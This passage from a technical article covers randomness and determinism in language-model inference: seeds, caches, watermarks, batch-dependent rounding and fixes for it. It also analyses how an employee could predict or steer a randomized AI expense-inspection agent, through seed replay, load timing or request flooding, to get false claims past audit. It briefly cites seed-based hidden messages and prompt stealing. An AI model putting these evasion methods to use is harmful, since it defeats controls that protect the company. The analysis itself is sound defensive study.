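$$4p(1-h)(1-p) + p\,(h + (1-h)p) = (4-3h)\,p - 3(1-h)\,p^2$$

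With $h = 0$ this is the original $4p - 3p^2$. The slope is zero at

$$p = \frac{4-3h}{6(1-h)}$$

and putting that value back in gives a payoff of

$$\frac{(4-3h)^2}{12(1-h)}$$

This holds for $h$ up to 2/3, where the best $p$ reaches 1. For larger $h$, the driver does best to drive on every time and collect 1, as he could without any randomness. The table gives some values, along with the payoff of $4/3 - 2h/3$ for a driver who doesn't know about the cache and keeps to his old plan of $p = 2/3$.

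| Chance $h$ that the cache returns the first answer | Best $p$ | Best payoff | Payoff if $p$ stays at 2/3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.67 | 1.33 | 1.33 |
| 0.25 | 0.72 | 1.17 | 1.17 |
| 0.5 | 0.83 | 1.04 | 1.00 |
| 0.67 | 1 | 1.00 | 0.89 |
| 1 | 1 | 1.00 | 0.67 |

At $h = 0.5$, even a driver who adjusts his plan loses seven-eighths of the gain from randomizing. A driver who doesn't adjust gains nothing at that point, and with more caching he does worse than if he had never randomized. An operator who adds a cache to a working system without telling whoever chose the probabilities puts the agent in the second driver's position.

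### Prompt caches

Prompt caching, or prefix caching, stores a model's intermediate results rather than its answers. A language model processes text from left to right, and its results for the opening part don't depend on what comes later, so the host can reuse them for other requests that begin with the same text. The expense agent's instructions are the same for every claim, so a prompt cache avoids processing them again. The model still processes the new claim and computes probabilities for the next token, and the software still makes a draw.

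According to Anthropic's Python reference page *Create a Message*, as of November 2026, a request with a maximum response length of 0 tokens fills the prompt cache without generating a response, so the cache holds no answer for a later request to copy. The cached results last five minutes by default, or an hour if the operator requests it.

The name or description of a cache can be misleading about what it stores. OpenAI's prompt cache keeps prefixes for up to 24 hours, according to the company's reference page in May 2026. But a neighbouring entry on that page described one of the cache's options as a way to "cache responses for similar requests", which sounds like a similarity-based response cache. An operator who wants to know whether repeated claims get fresh draws has to check what the cache stores, and whether any other software between the agent and the model keeps whole answers.

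### Settings on a company's own servers

A company that runs its own inference software can change most of these settings, so its defaults matter mainly when nobody thinks about them.

llama.cpp has the safer default for an agent like this one, since it picks an unpredictable seed when the user doesn't supply one. Users can still fix the seed, and Mächtle and colleagues relied on this in June 2026 when they hid messages in it. Hugging Face Transformers makes its draws through PyTorch, so a line elsewhere in the program that resets PyTorch's generator before every claim would produce the all-or-none result.

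SGLang is another open-source program for serving models. In September 2025, LMSYS's *Towards Deterministic Inference in SGLang and Reproducible RL Training* introduced a deterministic mode, which the operator has to switch on, and a seed for each request. The new sampling routine uses the Gumbel-max trick but computes the noise from the seed with a hash function, a fixed formula that scrambles its input. The same input and seed therefore always produce the same token, even above temperature zero. LMSYS recommends the mode mainly for debugging and reproducibility. If the expense agent ran in this mode, twenty copies of a false claim sent with the same seed would all get the same decision.

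vLLM has moved in the same direction. An earlier version of vLLM's *Reproducibility* ruled out reproducible results for online serving, where requests arrive unpredictably. By September 2026 vLLM offered them through batch invariance, a mode in which a request's result doesn't depend on how many other requests the server processes with it. The promise only covers runs on the same hardware with the same version of vLLM.

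### Settings offered by OpenAI, Anthropic and Google

Companies that rent access to a model use an API, an interface through which their programs send requests to the host. The host decides which settings the API accepts, and two of the largest hosts have been removing settings.

OpenAI's Chat Completions interface still offered a seed in May 2026. OpenAI marked it as a beta feature and promised a "best effort" to sample deterministically, but did not guarantee it. Each response can include a system fingerprint, a code that identifies the configuration of OpenAI's servers. According to an undated OpenAI guide, outputs will "mostly be identical" if the seed, settings and fingerprint all match, but the fingerprint may change a few times a year because of updates. Microsoft, which offers a similar seed on its Azure cloud service, warned in December 2025 that responses generally become less deterministic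 when the request allows a longer answer.

OpenAI may be phasing out the seed parameter. A user in *Is the seed parameter getting deprecated?*, a thread on OpenAI's forum, reported that the company had marked it as deprecated in Chat Completions and left it out of the newer Responses interface. This is a customer's observation, not a company announcement.

On OpenAI's recent models, whether an operator can set the temperature depends on reasoning effort, the setting that controls how much the model reasons before it answers. OpenAI's *Using GPT-6*, as it stood in late November 2026, tells programmers to remove the temperature and top-p from a request unless reasoning effort is "none". GPT-6.1 Terra, GPT-6 Sol and GPT-6 Luna offer that option, but GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.1 Sol don't, so operators can't set a temperature for those two.

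Anthropic has gone further by removing temperature, top-p and top-k from its Python library. In September 2025 it still gave a default temperature of 1.0, on a scale from 0 to 1, and noted that even 0.0 would not make results fully deterministic. The same text appeared in February 2026 in Anthropic's *Method*, a reference page for Ruby programmers. According to Anthropic's *Release notes*, version 1.0 of the Python library dropped the three settings on 20 August 2026, and Claude Haiku 5.5, released on 7 October, can reject requests that contain them. By late November the Python reference listed neither these settings nor a seed. Some older models still accept the settings, since a release note of 3 November discusses what happens when a request to Claude Sonnet 4.6 changes the temperature.

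In June 2026, LangChain, a company whose software connects programs to many different models, stated on its reference page that Google's models use a random seed by default. It also stated that repeating a response with a fixed seed is done on a best-effort basis and is not guaranteed.

With these withdrawals, the expense agent's operator can't accidentally switch off the randomness by setting the temperature to zero, or give every claim the same seed. But the operator also can't use a seed to reproduce a disputed decision, or adjust the temperature to correct a wrong inspection rate, and has to rewrite the instructions to correct the rate instead.

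Software between the operator and the host can change a setting without warning. OpenRouter is a service that passes requests on to many hosts. According to its *Claude 5 Sonnet Migration Guide*, as of June 2026, it ignores temperature, top-p and top-k for Claude Sonnet 5 without returning an error. Agno, a toolkit for building agents, had a bug that treated a temperature of 0, and only 0, as if the operator had set none, so Claude ran at the default of about 1.0. Agno's *Honor temperature=0 on Claude for deterministic output* (2026) announced the fix in May. Until then, an operator could have approved and deployed an agent as deterministic when it was making random choices.

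### Watermarks

In September 2026, Anthropic also began to change how its models' random choices are made, by adding a text watermark. A text watermark is a statistical pattern in a model's choice of words that lets someone with the right key recognize the text later. Anthropic's *How Claude's text watermark works* (2026) explains that a secret key and the few preceding words now determine which word comes next, instead of an arbitrary random number. According to the company's *How Claude marks AI-generated content*, as of September 2026 the watermark applies to supported models worldwide, including when customers reach them through other companies' cloud services. Anthropic introduced it to comply with the European Union's AI Act.

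The employee can't compute the draws without the key, which Anthropic has. It is less certain that the draws for different claims are independent. If the agent always writes "Decision:" just before its choice, a draw that depended only on the key and those preceding words would be the same for every claim, as with a fixed seed.

The effect may be weaker than this. Sebastian Raschka, who writes about machine learning, describes the watermark as a bias towards tokens with favourable scores, which would leave room for ordinary chance. Anthropic says it acts on choices that matter little to the reader, such as "overcast" or "grey", and has no effect when only one word will do. A choice with probabilities of 0.8 and 0.2 lies between those cases. Anthropic's article doesn't discuss what happens when the same few words come before a choice in thousands of separate answers.

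An operator can check for most of these problems by sending the same claim twenty times. If the model gives "inspect" a probability of 0.2 and each request gets a fresh draw, the chance of twenty identical decisions is about 1%. Identical decisions therefore suggest a temperature near zero, a filter, a repeated seed, a response cache or possibly a watermark, though the test doesn't show which. A vLLM server that started from seed 0 would pass, because its draws differ between requests and repeat only after a restart.

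## Numerical differences caused by server load

At temperature zero the software makes no random draw, yet the same request often gets different answers. The differences come from rounding, which on most servers depends on how many other requests arrive at the same moment. An operator might hope to use this variation in place of a random draw.

### Why the order of addition matters

The order in which a computer adds numbers can change the result, because computers store most numbers with a fixed number of significant digits. Suppose a computer keeps three. If it adds 4 to 1,230, it rounds the exact answer, 1,234, back to 1,230. Adding another 4 gives 1,230 again. But if it adds the two 4s first, it gets 8, and adding that to 1,230 gives 1,238, which it rounds to 1,240.

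Real computers keep more digits but have the same problem. *Defeating Nondeterminism in LLM Inference*, a September 2025 article by Horace He of the AI company Thinking Machines Lab, gives an example in the programming language Python, where (0.1 + 1e20) - 1e20 equals 0, while 0.1 + (1e20 - 1e20) equals 0.1. Python keeps only about sixteen digits, so adding 0.1 to 1e20, which is a 1 followed by twenty zeros, changes nothing. The article also adds the same eight numbers in 10,000 random orders and gets 102 different totals.

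Language models usually run on much less precise numbers than this. The common format is BF16, a 16-bit format that keeps only two or three decimal digits. Yuan, Li and colleagues (2025), in *Give Me FP32 or Give Me Death?*, add 0.0016, 0.0027 and 1 in BF16. Adding the two small numbers first gives about 1.008, while adding them to 1 one at a time gives exactly 1. In FP32, a 32-bit format, both orders give the same result. A language model adds up thousands of products to compute each number it passes to the next stage of its calculation, so such small differences have many chances to arise.

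### Why the order depends on other users

A server processes requests in batches because this is much faster than handling them one at a time. On the GPU, small programs called kernels do the arithmetic and divide it among many cores.

When a batch is large, a kernel can keep every core busy by giving each one whole sums to calculate. When it is small, some cores would have nothing to do, so a fast kernel splits each sum among several cores and adds up their partial totals, which changes the order of addition. On the three-digit computer, a single core that adds 1,230, 4, 4 and 4 from left to right gets 1,230. If two cores take two numbers each, they get 1,230 and 8, which add up to 1,238 and round to 1,240. If the same expense claim runs alone at seven in the morning and with thirty other requests at noon, the model's logits can differ slightly.

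Some GPU programs add numbers in whatever order the parallel cores finish, which is unpredictable, but the ones that calculate a language model's answer almost never do. Many people nonetheless attributed the numerical differences to this unpredictable order. Thinking Machines Lab quotes, as an example, a passage in which Yuan and colleagues wrote that "thread scheduling" determines the order.

Thinking Machines Lab supports this with a simple test. The company multiplied the same two large tables of numbers a thousand times on a GPU and got exactly the same result each time, even though thousands of calculations ran in parallel. It then calculated only the first row of the answer and compared it with the first row from the full multiplication. The two rows should be mathematically identical, but they differ, and in the same way every time the test runs.

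So the server itself is deterministic. If the same requests arrived and the server grouped them the same way, everyone would get the same answers again. A customer can't see or control the other requests, so their effect looks random. This also happens on processors other than GPUs, according to the article.

*Detent* (Xin, Feng and colleagues, 2026) points out that serving programs also choose between kernels according to the batch, and that two kernels can round the same sum differently. A prompt cache can also change the result, because the server groups the additions differently when it has already processed part of a request. LMSYS ran SGLang in its normal mode on texts with the same opening and varied how they were batched. Fifty trials produced up to 18 different outputs for a single prompt.

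### From a rounding error to a different answer

With greedy decoding, a rounding difference changes the output only if it changes which token is most probable. In one run reported by Yuan and colleagues, the model gave "know" a probability of 49.75% and "have" 43.91%. In another run, after the same preceding text, it gave "have" 46.65% and "know" 46.64%, so it output "have" instead of "know".

Once one token differs, every later token is computed from a different input. Thinking Machines Lab sent Qwen3-235B, a large open model, the prompt "Tell me about Richard Feynman" 1,000 times at temperature zero, generating 1,000 tokens each time. It got 80 different answers, and the most common appeared 78 times. All of them shared the same first 102 tokens, which ended with "Feynman was born on May 11, 1918, in". The next words were "Queens, New York" in 992 answers and "New York City" in the other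 eight. Most of the variety therefore came from later near-ties. When the company switched to kernels that add numbers in the same order at every batch size, all 1,000 answers were identical.

In *LLM-42*, Gond, Kamath and colleagues (2026) found the same pattern with ordinary chat requests. They ran 350 requests through a small Llama model one at a time, then again with about six arriving every second. The two outputs for a request typically matched for hundreds of tokens before the first difference, then usually differed again almost immediately.

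Yuan and colleagues measured how much this affects test scores. They ran four models on five sets of maths and programming problems, using greedy decoding and twelve configurations: two types of GPU, two or four GPUs, and batches of 8, 16 or 32. On a maths competition with 30 problems, the accuracy of DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Qwen-7B, which reasons at length before it answers, had a standard deviation of 9 percentage points across the configurations, or nearly three problems. The length of its answer to a given problem had an average standard deviation of about 9,200 tokens. For the two models that don't reason first, the standard deviation in accuracy was below 2 points.

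These figures are for BF16. In FP32, the reasoning model's accuracy on the competition was the same in all twelve configurations. On a larger set of maths problems, more than 90% of its answers differed between configurations in BF16, compared with 2.2% in FP32. The study changed the hardware as well as the batch size, so it overstates the differences a customer would see from load alone on one server.

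Xin and colleagues changed only the server load, giving Qwen3-30B 1,319 school maths problems 8 at a time, then 64 at a time, then all at once. The resulting rounding differences changed the text of the answer on 790 problems (60%), but changed the final number on only 33 (2.5%). With Llama-3.1-70B, the text changed on 37% of problems and the final number on 1.2%.

*A Paired Testing Protocol for Batch-Conditioned Refusal Robustness in LLM Serving* (Kadadekar, 2026) tested whether the batch changed a model's decision to comply with a request or refuse it. This yes-or-no decision is closer to what the expense agent does. An automated scorer flagged dozens of changes in three small models, but many were refusals with different wording. A manual check of 63 flagged cases found only 17 real changes, which puts the overall rate at about 0.16%. When Kadadekar later reran 55 flagged cases, 22 changed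 again on standard vLLM and none changed in vLLM's batch-invariant mode.

### Batch-mates in mixture-of-experts models

In some models, other requests can have a larger effect than rounding. A mixture-of-experts model contains many smaller networks, called experts, and sends each token to only a few of them, which reduces the computation needed to run the model. Both Qwen3 models above with large batch effects are mixture-of-experts models.

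Hayes, Shumailov and Yona (2024) showed in *Buffer Overflow in Mixture of Experts* that the requests in a batch can affect one another if each expert accepts only a limited number of tokens. When other requests have filled an expert, it doesn't process a token that would otherwise have gone to it, and the model computes something different. They showed this on a small scale with the open model Mixtral, after adding a limit. Mixtral normally has no limit and was not affected without one. Later that year, *Stealing User Prompts from Mixture of Experts* described another design that lets requests affect one another, in which each expert picks a fixed number of tokens from the whole batch.

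More recent tests suggest that widely used open models don't have this problem, though they do have the ordinary one. Xin and colleagues ran a request to Qwen3-30B alongside up to 32 others of various lengths. With the order of addition fixed, the result was identical to the last bit. *Inference for Reasoning Models* (2026) compared this model with a similar one that has no experts, using one prompt and five different batches. In the first test, the mixture-of-experts model gave four different answers and the other model gave two. In five repeats of the test, the counts fell to two and one, so the size of any difference between the two types is uncertain.

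A host could bring the effect back by deliberately making requests depend on each other. *XShare* (2026) speeds up mixture-of-experts models by having the requests in a batch share experts, and it reports how much accuracy falls when the batch mixes questions from four different tests. If a host uses a method like this, fixing the order of addition won't be enough to make a request's answer independent of the other requests in the batch.

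### Ways to make the answers repeatable

The simplest fix is to process each request alone, but this wastes most of the GPU's capacity. Researchers have therefore looked for ways to batch requests without affecting the answers.

Thinking Machines Lab wrote batch-invariant kernels, which add numbers in the same order whatever the batch size. For example, such a kernel can always split a sum of 1,000 terms into three pieces of 256 and one of 232, while an ordinary kernel would choose the number of pieces according to how many cores are free. Batch-invariant kernels are slower because they can't adapt to the free cores. Generating 1,000 answers of about 100 tokens took 26 seconds with standard vLLM, 55 seconds with the first version of the new kernels, and 42 seconds after one of them was improved. The company had not tried hard to make them fast.

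SGLang's deterministic mode builds on these kernels and applies to every request on the server, so it also slows requests from customers who don't need it. Gond and colleagues found that SGLang produced 931 tokens per second with eleven ordinary requests running at once. When one of the eleven needed a repeatable answer, the whole batch had to use the slower kernels, and the speed fell to 415 tokens per second.

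LLM-42 lets the customer choose, for each request, whether the answer must be repeatable. If so, the server first generates a few dozen tokens in the usual fast way. It then runs the model over those tokens again in a batch of fixed size, where the additions always happen in the same order, and compares the results. If they agree, it sends the tokens to the customer. If not, it keeps the tokens before the first disagreement, takes the next token from the second run, discards the rest and continues from there. In the test with eleven requests, this produced 911 tokens per second. The method works because rounding seldom changes a token, so more than half of all requests need no corrections.

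Detent, a system by Xin and colleagues, is based on the observation that many fast kernels are already batch-invariant and that numerical differences come from switching between them. It fixes which kernels to use before the server starts, based on a sample of the expected traffic. The server may slow down if the traffic changes. In the worst case, settings tuned for short chats took four times as long on long documents as settings tuned for those documents. *CoRun* (2026) and *BlockLock* (2026) instead keep the shape of the batch constant. CoRun does this by filling the empty places in the batch. BlockLock adds 5 to 7% to the response time.

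None of these methods guarantees the same answer on a different type of GPU. Yuan and colleagues designed LayerCast to keep answers the same across GPU types. It stores the model's weights in BF16 to save memory but converts them to FP32 for each calculation. The order of addition still varies, but the rounding errors become so small that they rarely change a token. In their tests, fewer than 3.4% of answers differed between configurations.

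*Accelerating the Mitigation of LLM Inference Nondeterminism Across GPU Architectures* (Cooper, Jeong and colleagues, 2026) goes further with a system called ReproFuse. It also calculates in FP32, but the order of addition depends only on the dimensions of the problem. It avoids the GPU's specialized matrix units because these round differently from one generation to the next. With ReproFuse, the linear layers, which do most of the model's arithmetic, gave bit-for-bit identical results on three generations of Nvidia GPU (the A100, L40S and H100).

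Cooper and colleagues compared whole answers from three models on four sets of problems. In ordinary BF16, between 31% and 100% of the problems got different text on at least two of the GPUs. LayerCast reduced this to 0.51% or less. ReproFuse eliminated the differences in eleven of the twelve combinations of model and problem set. In the twelfth, a single problem differed by one token, which didn't affect the final answer. That difference came from the attention calculation, which ReproFuse doesn't yet control.

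The table gives the costs. They come from different models and hardware, so they are only roughly comparable.

| Remedy | Reported cost | Same answers on other types of GPU? |
|---|---|---|
| Thinking Machines Lab's kernels | 42 seconds instead of 26 | No |
| SGLang's deterministic mode | 34% slower on average according to LMSYS; 1.6 to 6.3 times the usual time per token with larger models, according to Xin and colleagues | No |
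| vLLM's batch-invariant mode | 2.8 to 10.3 times the usual time per token, according to Xin and colleagues | No |
| LLM-42 | 3% longer median response time if 2% of requests use it, and much more if all do | No |
| Detent | 4 to 17% more time per token | No |
| LayerCast | 34% less memory than full FP32, but as much data to read for each token | Nearly always |
| ReproFuse | 1.2 to 3.1 times as fast as LayerCast | Yes for the linear layers, nearly always for whole answers |

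An operator who sees different answers to the same request should also check that the full prompts were identical. Cooper and colleagues noticed that the standard template for Llama 3.2 inserts the current date into the prompt. When a series of tests ran past midnight, up to 38% of problems appeared to get different answers on different GPUs solely because the date had changed.

### Rounding as a source of randomness

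Suppose the company runs its expense agent at temperature zero and hopes that variation in server load will make the inspections unpredictable. This fails if the agent answers with a single token, because rounding changes the answer only when the top tokens are almost tied.

To find how close a tie must be for the chosen token to change, Cooper and colleagues measured the gap between the two highest logits at each token and how much this gap changed between types of GPU. In BF16, the median change was 0.063. Where the chosen token changed, the median gap was 0.125, which corresponds to probabilities of about 53% and 47%. The expense agent's probabilities of 0.8 and 0.2 correspond to a gap of 1.39, or 22 times the median change. About 1% of tokens had a gap below 0.1. Changes in the batch on a single GPU had less effect, leaving the gap exactly the same at 95 to 99% of tokens.

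The agent therefore approves every claim, whether or not the server is busy. For the same reason, when the temperature is above zero and the seed is known, rounding makes only a small share of attempts to reproduce an answer fail.

An agent that reasons before it decides is less predictable. A few hundred tokens of reasoning are likely to contain some near-ties, and a different word early on could lead to a different decision. Twenty copies of one claim might then include a few inspections, but no mechanism sets their share at one in five. In the tests by Xin and colleagues, server load changed the text of most answers from Qwen3-30B but changed the final result of only 2.5%.

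The operator could also create a near-tie on purpose by asking the model to choose between heads and tails with equal probability, but the results still would not follow the model's probabilities. In the answers about Feynman, rounding could change the token after "in" only if the two options had almost the same probability. A sampler at temperature 1 would presumably have chosen each of them about equally often, but the server's load produced a split of 992 to 8. An exact tie would not help either, because SGLang always picks the tied token that comes first in its list.

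The choices also would not be independent. Suppose "inspect" and "approve" are almost tied for taxi claims, and the rounding favours "inspect" when fewer than nine requests share the batch and "approve" otherwise. If batches are smaller than nine at night and larger during office hours, the agent would inspect every taxi claim at night and none during office hours. Claims that arrive together would tend to get the same decision, like the claims that share the clerk's single ball. There are also few possible outcomes. When LMSYS sent one prompt fifty times in batches of different sizes, SGLang's normal mode gave only three or four different outputs.

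An employee who noticed the pattern could wait for a busy hour, or send a lot of other requests at the same time as a false claim. Raising the load this way would be easier on a small company server than on a cloud service with thousands of customers, where one person's requests hardly affect the load. The number of other requests seems to matter more than their content. Kadadekar tested whether the mix of requests in a batch changed a model's decisions and found no overall effect. But the test could only have detected a difference of at least about 5 percentage points, and Kadadekar could confirm for only 22% of the requests that they had shared a batch.

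The host has much more control over this variation than the employee does. It decides how to group the requests and which kernels to use, and it can record both. It can also remove the variation by turning on a batch-invariant mode, without the operator changing any settings. Hosts that train their own models have a reason to do this. In reinforcement learning, a model generates answers and then learns from the scores they receive, and small rounding differences between the two steps can make the training fail. Thinking Machines Lab and Xin and colleagues both saw this happen in their experiments and prevented it by making the arithmetic identical in the two steps.

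## Predicting a choice by rerunning the model with its seed

Rounding adds too little variation to replace a random draw, so it also does little to stop someone from repeating one. To replay a draw, someone runs the same model again on the same input, with the same settings and seed. Programmers use replays to find faults, and auditors use them to check a decision afterwards. Before filing a claim, an employee could use one to learn whether the expense agent will inspect it.

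The argument that this works has three premises and a conclusion:

1. The weights, input, settings, seed and arithmetic determine the agent's output.
2. The predictor has all five.
3. The predictor can finish a replay before the choice takes effect.
4. Therefore the predictor knows the choice in advance.

The conclusion follows from the premises, so a company that wants unpredictable inspections has to make at least one of the premises false.

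### Whether the five inputs determine the output

*Vosti* (Qin, Du and colleagues, 2026) formally defines something close to premise 1. It calls an inference system deterministic if two requests with the same prompt and the same starting sampler state always produce identical logits and tokens, for as long as both runs last. The weights, hardware and software have to be the same, but the other requests on the server and the contents of its prompt cache must make no difference.

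Most servers don't meet this definition. Qin and colleagues ran the same prompts through Llama 3.1 8B alone and in various batches, and standard vLLM produced identical logits in only 177 of 296 comparisons. vLLM's batch-invariant mode produced identical logits in all 296, but with Gemma 3 4B it did so in only 193 or 242 cases, depending on which kernels it used for part of the computation. Qin and colleagues' own program, Vosti, produced identical logits in every comparison.

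This mostly concerns premise 2, though it looks like an objection to premise 1. Even if other people's requests affect the rounding, the output is still determined, but partly by requests that the customer can't see.

Hardware that gives different results on identical runs is a more serious problem. *Seal, Then Sample* (2026) reports that 4 of 20 repeat runs of one model, with the same input and seed, differed from the original. The paper attributes this to the order of calculations on the GPU but doesn't identify the responsible kernel. *EigenAI* (Alves, Stephens and colleagues, 2026) traced some unexplained differences to faulty memory, and turning on error correction fixed the problem. Such variation makes a replay less certain, but 16 correct predictions out of 20 would still be useful to an opponent.

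Premise 1 holds for llama.cpp and vLLM because they use seeded generators. It would be false for a server that took each draw from a physical source of randomness, because there would be no seed to reuse.

### Who has the inputs

The table lists what four parties normally have. The operator here rents a model from a host. The third column describes an employee who has downloaded the open model that the agent uses, and the fourth describes someone who can only send requests to a closed model.

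| | Host | Operator | User of an open-weight model | Outsider with API access |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Weights | Yes | Only if the model is open | Yes | No |
| Private instructions (system prompt) | Yes | Yes | No, unless they leak | No, unless they leak |
| The claim | Once it arrives | Once it arrives | Yes, if they wrote it | Yes, if they wrote it |
| Timestamps and tool results | Once they are in the prompt | Once they are in the prompt | Some can be guessed | Some can be guessed |
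| Temperature, filters and sampling method | Yes | The ones it can set | Can try the defaults | Can try the defaults |
| Seed and position in the random stream | Yes | The seed, if it sends one | Only if the seed is a known default and traffic is light | No |
| Hardware, kernels and other requests | Yes | No | Can copy the hardware, but not the traffic | No |

The host has everything needed to rerun the model but hardly needs to, since it can read the agent's answer before passing it on. A company that runs its own servers is both operator and host, so its system administrators are in the same position.

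The other parties usually lack part of the input. An employee sees the claim but not the company's instructions. The agent may also look up exchange rates, earlier claims or a fraud score before it decides. Exchange rates are public and the employee knows their own earlier claims, but a fraud score from an internal system is hard to guess. Even an auditor with full access needs a record of what these lookups returned. In the EigenAI system, a request can include a cryptographic fingerprint of every document and tool result it refers to, so that a later replay has to use the same ones.

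Software adds some of the model's input, which is easy to overlook. In November 2025, Karvonen and colleagues sent 2,000 prompts to five companies that served the open model Llama 3.1 8B, and compared the answers with those from their own copy of the model. They used temperature zero, where a replay needs no seed. Two of the companies, Cerebras and DeepInfra, wrapped each prompt in an older template with an older system prompt, which probably explains much of the difference in their answers. Llama 3.2's template also inserts a date into the prompt, which is hidden but easy to guess.

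Someone without the model's weights can sometimes predict its choice by having the host rerun the model. If an API accepts a seed, an outsider who has learned the company's instructions and seed can send the same request and read the answer. However, OpenAI promises only a best effort at repeating an answer, and Anthropic's current API doesn't accept a seed.

The predictor also doesn't need to know every input exactly. Suppose the employee knows the draw but guesses the instructions badly, so their copy of the model gives "inspect" a probability of 0.1 instead of 0.2. If the agent answers with a single token, the replay is wrong only when the draw lands between 0.1 and 0.2, so it predicts 90% of decisions correctly. Always guessing "approve" would be correct 80% of the time.

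### Finishing in time

Predicting an answer by replay takes about as long as the original run, because the predictor doesn't have the text yet and the model has to generate it one token at a time. Someone checking an answer afterwards already has the text and can feed all of it through the model at once. According to Karvonen and colleagues, this often processes three to five times as many tokens per second.

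But the employee's replay can run more slowly than the agent, because the employee writes the claim and decides when to file it. They can spend a whole weekend on the replay. They only have to finish it before filing, because they can't take back a false claim after that.

Premise 3 is false if one of the inputs doesn't exist until the employee has filed. The date in a prompt is no obstacle. If the prompt contains the time to the second, the employee can cover a whole minute with 60 replays, but still has to know which second the claim will arrive in. A seed that the host picks at random on arrival is much harder to predict. Trying all 4.3 billion of llama.cpp's possible seeds would only show that roughly a fifth of them lead to an inspection.

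EigenAI takes the opposite approach, because its purpose is to let others check the output of agents that trade or settle bets. The sender of a request specifies the seed, the GPU type and the software versions before the run begins, which makes the agent's decision easy to check afterwards. The published record is encrypted, so outsiders don't learn the seed from it. But a sender with the weights and a matching GPU could predict the decision by running the same request privately beforehand.

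### How much protection rounding gives

Even a predictor with the right seed may get slightly different logits from the host's. The following figures are illustrative.

Suppose the agent answers with a single token, and the host calculates a probability of 0.200 for "inspect" while the predictor calculates 0.201. Both use the same draw, so the replay is wrong only when the draw lands between 0.200 and 0.201, which happens about once in 1,000 claims.

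The error could be larger if the predictor uses a different type of GPU. Cooper and colleagues measured how much the logit gap changes between GPU types. The median change would move a probability of 0.2 to about 0.21, which would make the replay wrong about once in 100 claims.

Reasoning before the decision gives more protection, because one different token can change all the later ones. If each token has a probability $p$ of diverging and there are $L$ tokens before the decision, the whole text matches with probability

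$$(1-p)^L$$

| Tokens before the decision | Whole text matches if $p = 0.001$ | Whole text matches if $p = 0.01$ |
|---|---|---|
| 10 | 99% | 90% |
| 100 | 90% | 37% |
| 1,000 | 37% | 0.004% |

The formula assumes that every token is equally likely to diverge, independently of the others. In practice, most tokens are nearly certain and a few are nearly tied. Cooper and colleagues tested a version of the formula against their comparisons of GPU types at temperature zero, calculating $p$ from the measured gaps and rounding differences. In the 18 cases where some texts had diverged, the predicted share was typically about one and a half times the measured one. The formula gives the right order of magnitude but somewhat overestimates the protection.

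More precise arithmetic helps the predictor but never guarantees an exact replay. Cooper and colleagues found that the number of tokens at risk of changing is roughly proportional to the size of the rounding differences, so cutting those differences to a tenth makes changed tokens about ten times rarer.

### Measured agreement with a shared seed

Karvonen and colleagues made the most detailed measurements. In their method, Token-DiFR, a provider generates text with a seed that the checker also has. The checker runs the finished text through its own copy of the model and works out which token it would have picked at each position with the same random numbers.

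They used 2,000 chat prompts with answers of up to 512 tokens, at temperature 1 with top-p and top-k filters. The checker always ran vLLM on a single Nvidia H200 GPU, while the provider's setup varied. The table shows the share of tokens that were the same in both.

| Provider's setup | Llama 3.1 8B | Qwen3-8B | Qwen3-30B-A3B |
|---|---|---|---|
| Same as the checker's | 99% | 99% | 100% (rounded) |
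| Model split over four H200s | 99% | 99% | 98% |
| One A100, an older GPU | 99% | 99% | 97% |
| Hugging Face Transformers on an H200 | 99% | 99% | 95% |
| Temperature 1.1 instead of 1.0 | 97% | 98% | 99% |
| Weights compressed to 4 bits | 92% | 92% | 93% |
| Different seed | 76% | 79% | 85% |

For the two smaller models, the type of GPU made almost no difference. Agreement was lower for Qwen3-30B-A3B, a mixture-of-experts model, and in two of its setups it was below the "over 98%" that Karvonen and colleagues report overall.

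The last row shows how much of this agreement does not depend on the seed. Most tokens in ordinary prose are so likely that nearly any draw selects them. With Llama, 24% of the tokens differed under the wrong seed and about 1% under the right one. The 4-bit row matters for a predictor with little money, because a compressed copy of the model needs much less memory and, with the right seed, still picks the same token more than nine times out of ten.

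These rates don't carry over directly to predictions, because the checker has the provider's text and a predictor doesn't. After a mismatch, the checker continues from the provider's token, so the error doesn't spread, but a predictor has to continue from its own token. At the 1% mismatch rate of the smaller models, the formula gives only a 37% chance of predicting 100 tokens in a row correctly.

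But part of the mismatch may come from the checking method. Qin and colleagues compared the logits that standard vLLM computes while generating text with those it computes when reading the same text in one pass. For Llama 3.1 8B, they were identical in only 53 of 384 cases. A predictor who generates text the way the host does avoids this source of error.

Whole texts can match much better than the formula suggests when the conditions are the same. Alves and colleagues report that all 10,000 runs on two H100 machines matched in both logits and text when they used a version of llama.cpp modified to fix the order of addition. The company that sells this service ran the test itself. No runs matched between an A100 and an H100, but the test counted any difference in the logits as a failure. The logits differed by only about one part in ten million, so the text may well have been the same.

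Cooper and colleagues compared pairs of answers generated without such modifications, at temperature zero and on a single type of GPU. Only the makeup of the batches varied. For each combination of model and problem set, the text differed at all in about a quarter of the pairs or fewer.

Using a different processor doesn't always prevent seed recovery either. Mächtle and colleagues generated text with llama.cpp on an ARM processor, then used an x86 processor to work out which draws could have produced it. They recovered the seed despite the numerical differences between the two processor families.

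### When a different text leads to the same decision

A replay can differ from the original in wording and still predict the decision. If the agent writes that a receipt "looks routine" and the replay writes "seems routine", both will probably approve the claim. In tests by Xin and colleagues, when server load changed the text of a maths answer, the final number rarely changed.

Differently worded solutions to a maths problem tend to reach the same answer because the problem has only one right answer. A clear-cut expense claim is similar. But suppose the agent randomizes as instructed, so that it gives "inspect" a probability of 0.2 after its reasoning, whatever the wording. If the two texts have the same length, the decision normally uses the same draw and comes out the same. If the lengths differ, the decision uses a different draw, and the two runs agree only by chance, with probability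 $0.8^2 + 0.2^2 = 0.68$.

In the example with 1,000 tokens, the worst case for the predictor is that every diverged text leads to a new draw. The replay is then right with probability $0.37 + 0.63 \times 0.68$, or about 80%. This is no better than guessing "approve" every time.

The replay still helps the employee tell safer claims from riskier ones. The chance of an inspection falls from 20% to about 13% when the replay ends in "approve" and rises to about 49% when it ends in "inspect".

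The employee can also check which predictions would change with small errors in the logits. For samplers that are hard to analyse, Karvonen and colleagues suggest adding small random errors to the logits, running the sampler perhaps 1,000 times and counting how often each token comes out. The employee could add similar errors during many full replays, and file a false claim only if nearly all of them end in "approve".

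### Repeated sampling without the seed

Someone without the seed can still run the model many times, but each run makes new draws. If the employee runs a claim 100 times on their own copy of the agent, they will see about 20 inspections, give or take 4. With 10,000 runs, they will know the probability of an inspection to within about half a percentage point. Their best guess for the claim they file is still "approve", which is right 80% of the time. Predicting from a single run with the wrong seed is less accurate, because that run agrees with the real decision only 68% of the time.

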